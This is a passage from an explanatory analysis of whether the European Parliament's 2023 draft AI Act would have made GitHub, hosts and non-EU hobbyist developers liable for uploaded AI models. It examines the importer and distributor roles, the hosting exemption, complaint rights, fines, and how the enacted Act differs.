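| The hobbyist | Provider, if the upload counted as placing the model on the EU market | All of Article 28b, if it was a foundation model |
| GitHub | Host, and possibly distributor | None for a foundation model; distributors had to check high-risk systems |
| Someone in Berlin who tries the model at home | None | None |
| A Berlin company that uses the model for work | Deployer | Few, unless it used the model in a high-risk system |
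| A Berlin company that supplies the model to customers under the hobbyist's name | Importer | Checks on high-risk systems only |

### GitHub as an importer

The post's opening, as Mowshowitz quotes it, said GitHub would be liable "as importers". An importer had to be established in the EU and had to place on the market a model carrying the name of someone outside the EU. The hobbyist's model carries such a name, but GitHub is an American company. A European subsidiary of GitHub could have met the requirement to be established in the EU, but it would also have had to place the model on the market itself. The hobbyist decides to publish the model, and GitHub stores the file.

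Even a genuine importer had no duties for a foundation model, because the importers' duties in Article 26 applied "Before placing a high-risk AI system on the market". Importers had to check that the provider had carried out the conformity assessment and written the technical documentation, and to put their own name and address on the system. The pages that the post cited for GitHub's liability include Article 28b, which imposed duties only on providers.

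### GitHub as a distributor

The distributor role fits a code repository better. It covered anyone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, who made an AI system available on the EU market. "Making available" meant supplying the system in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. GitHub is a business, so someone could argue that its free downloads qualify.

In October 2022, seven months before the post, GitHub asked lawmakers in its *EU AI Act – GitHub Position Paper* to clarify that platforms for sharing open-source software are not distributors. It compared itself to a logistics company that carries components between businesses. The comparison only partly helps GitHub, because EU product law gives some duties to companies that store, pack and dispatch goods for sellers.

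GitHub also argued that a model is only one layer of the software needed to run an AI system, so sharing a model is not the same as supplying a system. Parliament weakened this argument the following spring by regulating foundation models separately from AI systems. But those rules applied only to the models' providers, and distributors' duties still covered only AI systems.

Those duties were again limited to high-risk systems. Under Article 27, a distributor had to check that a system had its CE mark and documentation, and had to withhold the system if it had reason to think the system broke the rules. Parliament softened the duty to withhold by adding that a distributor should judge from "the information in its possession". Like importers, distributors came under the Act only if they were established or located in the EU.

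GitHub had no checks to make in any role for an ordinary language model. It could have had some if the Ohio hobbyist had uploaded a finished program for screening job applicants and a European arm of GitHub had counted as the program's distributor.

### What GitHub worried about

The request about distributors was one of five in the position paper. The other four were mainly meant to protect people who write and share AI code, although the first also mentioned people who host it. GitHub wanted the Act to state that code and models that cannot produce output on their own are not AI systems, and to exempt the sharing of open-source code and models as part of research and development. It also objected to rules for general-purpose AI that could cover a researcher who published a model without intending to sell it.

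By July 2023, GitHub's public statements were about developers. It warned that the Act might regulate open-source projects "as if they are commercial products or deployed AI systems", and did not mention any liability of its own. That month its chief legal officer, Shelley McKinley, wrote in Fortune (2023) that the Act would shape how AI is built and regulated around the world, and that open-source developers were taking note. GitHub has a commercial interest in those developers and may have reasons not to publicize its own legal risks. Still, the question its lawyers had identified concerned one definition and was much narrower than the liability that Delos Prime described.

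### The hosting exemption

Article 2(5) of the draft preserved the existing EU rules on the liability of "intermediary service providers". These were then in the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, and the Digital Services Act was about to replace them. The rules include the hosting exemption and also forbid governments from making hosts monitor everything they store.

The post claimed that the draft forbade safe harbours for open-source generative systems. This fits the misreading that Bjarnason suspected, in which the exclusion of foundation models applied to all of Article 2. He pointed out that this reading would also have excluded foundation models from the neighbouring paragraphs, which preserved consumer protection law and let member states pass stronger laws for workers, a result nobody in Parliament can have wanted.

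The wording supports him because the exclusion applied to "this exemption", in the singular. Recital 12 also repeated the hosting rule without any exception for foundation models.

Bjarnason concluded that hosts "don't have any additional liability under the AI Act". He was right about the duties in the draft, but he made the hosts' position sound safer than it was. He called the EU rules Europe's version of Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Section 230 generally protects a site even if it knows about the content, whereas the European exemption lapses if a host knows of something illegal and does not act quickly.

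In the Berlin case, GitHub would be protected as long as it knew of no problem. If a German regulator told GitHub that the model was a foundation model and that the hobbyist had not registered it, GitHub would have to decide whether the model was illegal. That would be hard because recital 12b left unclear whether a free upload triggered the duties. A cautious host would probably take the model down. A court or regulator could also order the removal, since the exemption does not prevent such orders.

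If GitHub ignored the warning, it would lose its protection, but that alone would not make it liable for a fine under the AI Act. The exemption only protects a host from liability that exists under some other rule, and the draft placed no duties on hosts of foundation models. GitHub might still face claims under national law for helping to distribute an unlawful product.

The exemption also covers only content that users store. GitHub would have been a provider like any other for its own products, such as Copilot, the AI coding assistant it sells.

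### Developers outside the EU

The post was right that the draft could apply to an American developer. Recital 10 applied the rules to providers "irrespective of whether they are established within the Union or in a third country". The Ohio hobbyist's duties therefore depended on whether a free upload counted as placing the model on the EU market.

Delos Prime relied on a different clause, which covered foreign providers and deployers if a system's output "is intended to be used in the Union". Parliament had narrowed this clause. The Commission's version applied if the output "is used" in the EU, which a foreign developer might not know about or be able to prevent. Under Parliament's wording, a single download in Berlin would not have been enough. The draft did not specify whose intention mattered or how to prove it, so a developer whose project page invited German users would have been in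 a weaker position than one who had only left the repository public.

The EU would have struggled to collect a fine from an American hobbyist with no money or business in Europe, because American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign fines. Mowshowitz quotes a Twitter user, Alice Maz, who asked whether those courts could be made to enforce European judgments. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, would not have had the same protection because it has offices across the EU.

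### Complaints and lawsuits

The draft gave third parties considerable power, but less than the post claimed. According to the post, they could compel regulators to impose fines, and Mowshowitz concluded that European governments would have "no choice".

Under Article 68a, people could complain to a national regulator about an AI system "relating to" them that they believed broke the rules. They could complain where they lived or worked, or where the breach took place, so the post was right that one system could face complaints in several countries. Under Article 68b, they could go to court if the regulator failed to handle the complaint or gave them no news for three months, or to challenge a binding decision that concerned them.

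A court could therefore make a regulator deal with a complaint. These articles did not entitle the complainant to have a fine imposed, and Article 71 let regulators issue orders or warnings instead. National authorities investigated breaches and set the penalties, so the post was wrong to say that enforcement would be "out of the hands of EU member states".

Article 68d of the draft, which the post did not mention, added the AI Act to the list of laws under which approved bodies, such as consumer organisations, can sue businesses on behalf of groups of consumers. They can do so without involving the AI regulator. Only traders can be sued this way, so a company selling a model would have been more exposed to such lawsuits than the hobbyist in Ohio.

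### The size of the fines

The fine in the post's opening, €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, was for breaches of Articles 10 and 13, which set data and transparency rules for high-risk systems. The maximum for foundation models was half that. In 2021 the Commission had proposed a maximum of €20 million or 4% for most breaches, which Parliament lowered. The table compares Parliament's maximums with those in the Act as adopted in 2024. For companies, the higher of the fixed amount and the percentage normally applies.

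| Breach | Parliament draft | Enacted Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited practices | €40 million or 7% | €35 million or 7% |
| Data and transparency rules for high-risk systems | €20 million or 4% | €15 million or 3% |
| Duties for foundation models, later general-purpose models | €10 million or 2% | €15 million or 3% |
| Misleading information to authorities | €5 million or 1% | €7.5 million or 1% |

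The post's later range of 2% to 4% was closer to the draft, although it left out the 7% for prohibited practices. The percentage applied only to companies, so the hobbyist's maximum was €10 million. Regulators had to consider the offender's size, whether the breach was deliberate, what the offender had done to limit the harm, and the interests of small businesses and startups. The article did not mention where a firm was based, although according to the post only European firms would get this leniency.

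Article 71, on penalties, barred providers from using contracts to pass fines or related legal costs to distributors, deployers or other third parties. Open-source licences usually disclaim all liability, but such a disclaimer would not have shifted a fine to the person who downloaded the model.

### The rules now in force

The enacted Act divides responsibility similarly. Lawmakers did not add the clarification GitHub had wanted, so the definition of a distributor in Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions* still covers anyone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, who makes an AI system available on the EU market. But Articles 23 and 24 give importers and distributors duties only for high-risk systems, and the duties for general-purpose models fall on providers. Article 2(5) preserves the hosting exemption, which is now in the Digital Services Act, and makes no exception for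 AI models.

Under Recital 103, making AI components available through open repositories does not in itself count as monetising them. Developers who do monetise their components lose the benefit of the open-source exemptions.

Developers outside the EU must still comply if they place a general-purpose model on the EU market. They normally have to appoint a representative in the EU first, but Article 54 exempts providers of open-source models unless the model poses systemic risk. A US hobbyist would probably have none of these obligations, because few people can afford the computing power needed to train a model that counts as general-purpose under the Commission's guidelines.

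For AI systems, the negotiators returned to the Commission's broader wording. The Act covers foreign providers and deployers if a system's output "is used" in the EU, although recital 22 still refers to intended use. In this respect the law is broader than the clause that alarmed Delos Prime.

It is unclear whether any authority had taken action against a host under the Act by late 2026. The Commission's power to fine companies over general-purpose models applies to the models' providers, not to sites that only store other people's models. Hugging Face hosts models and also helps develop them, and it has the same duties as any other provider for the models it provides itself.
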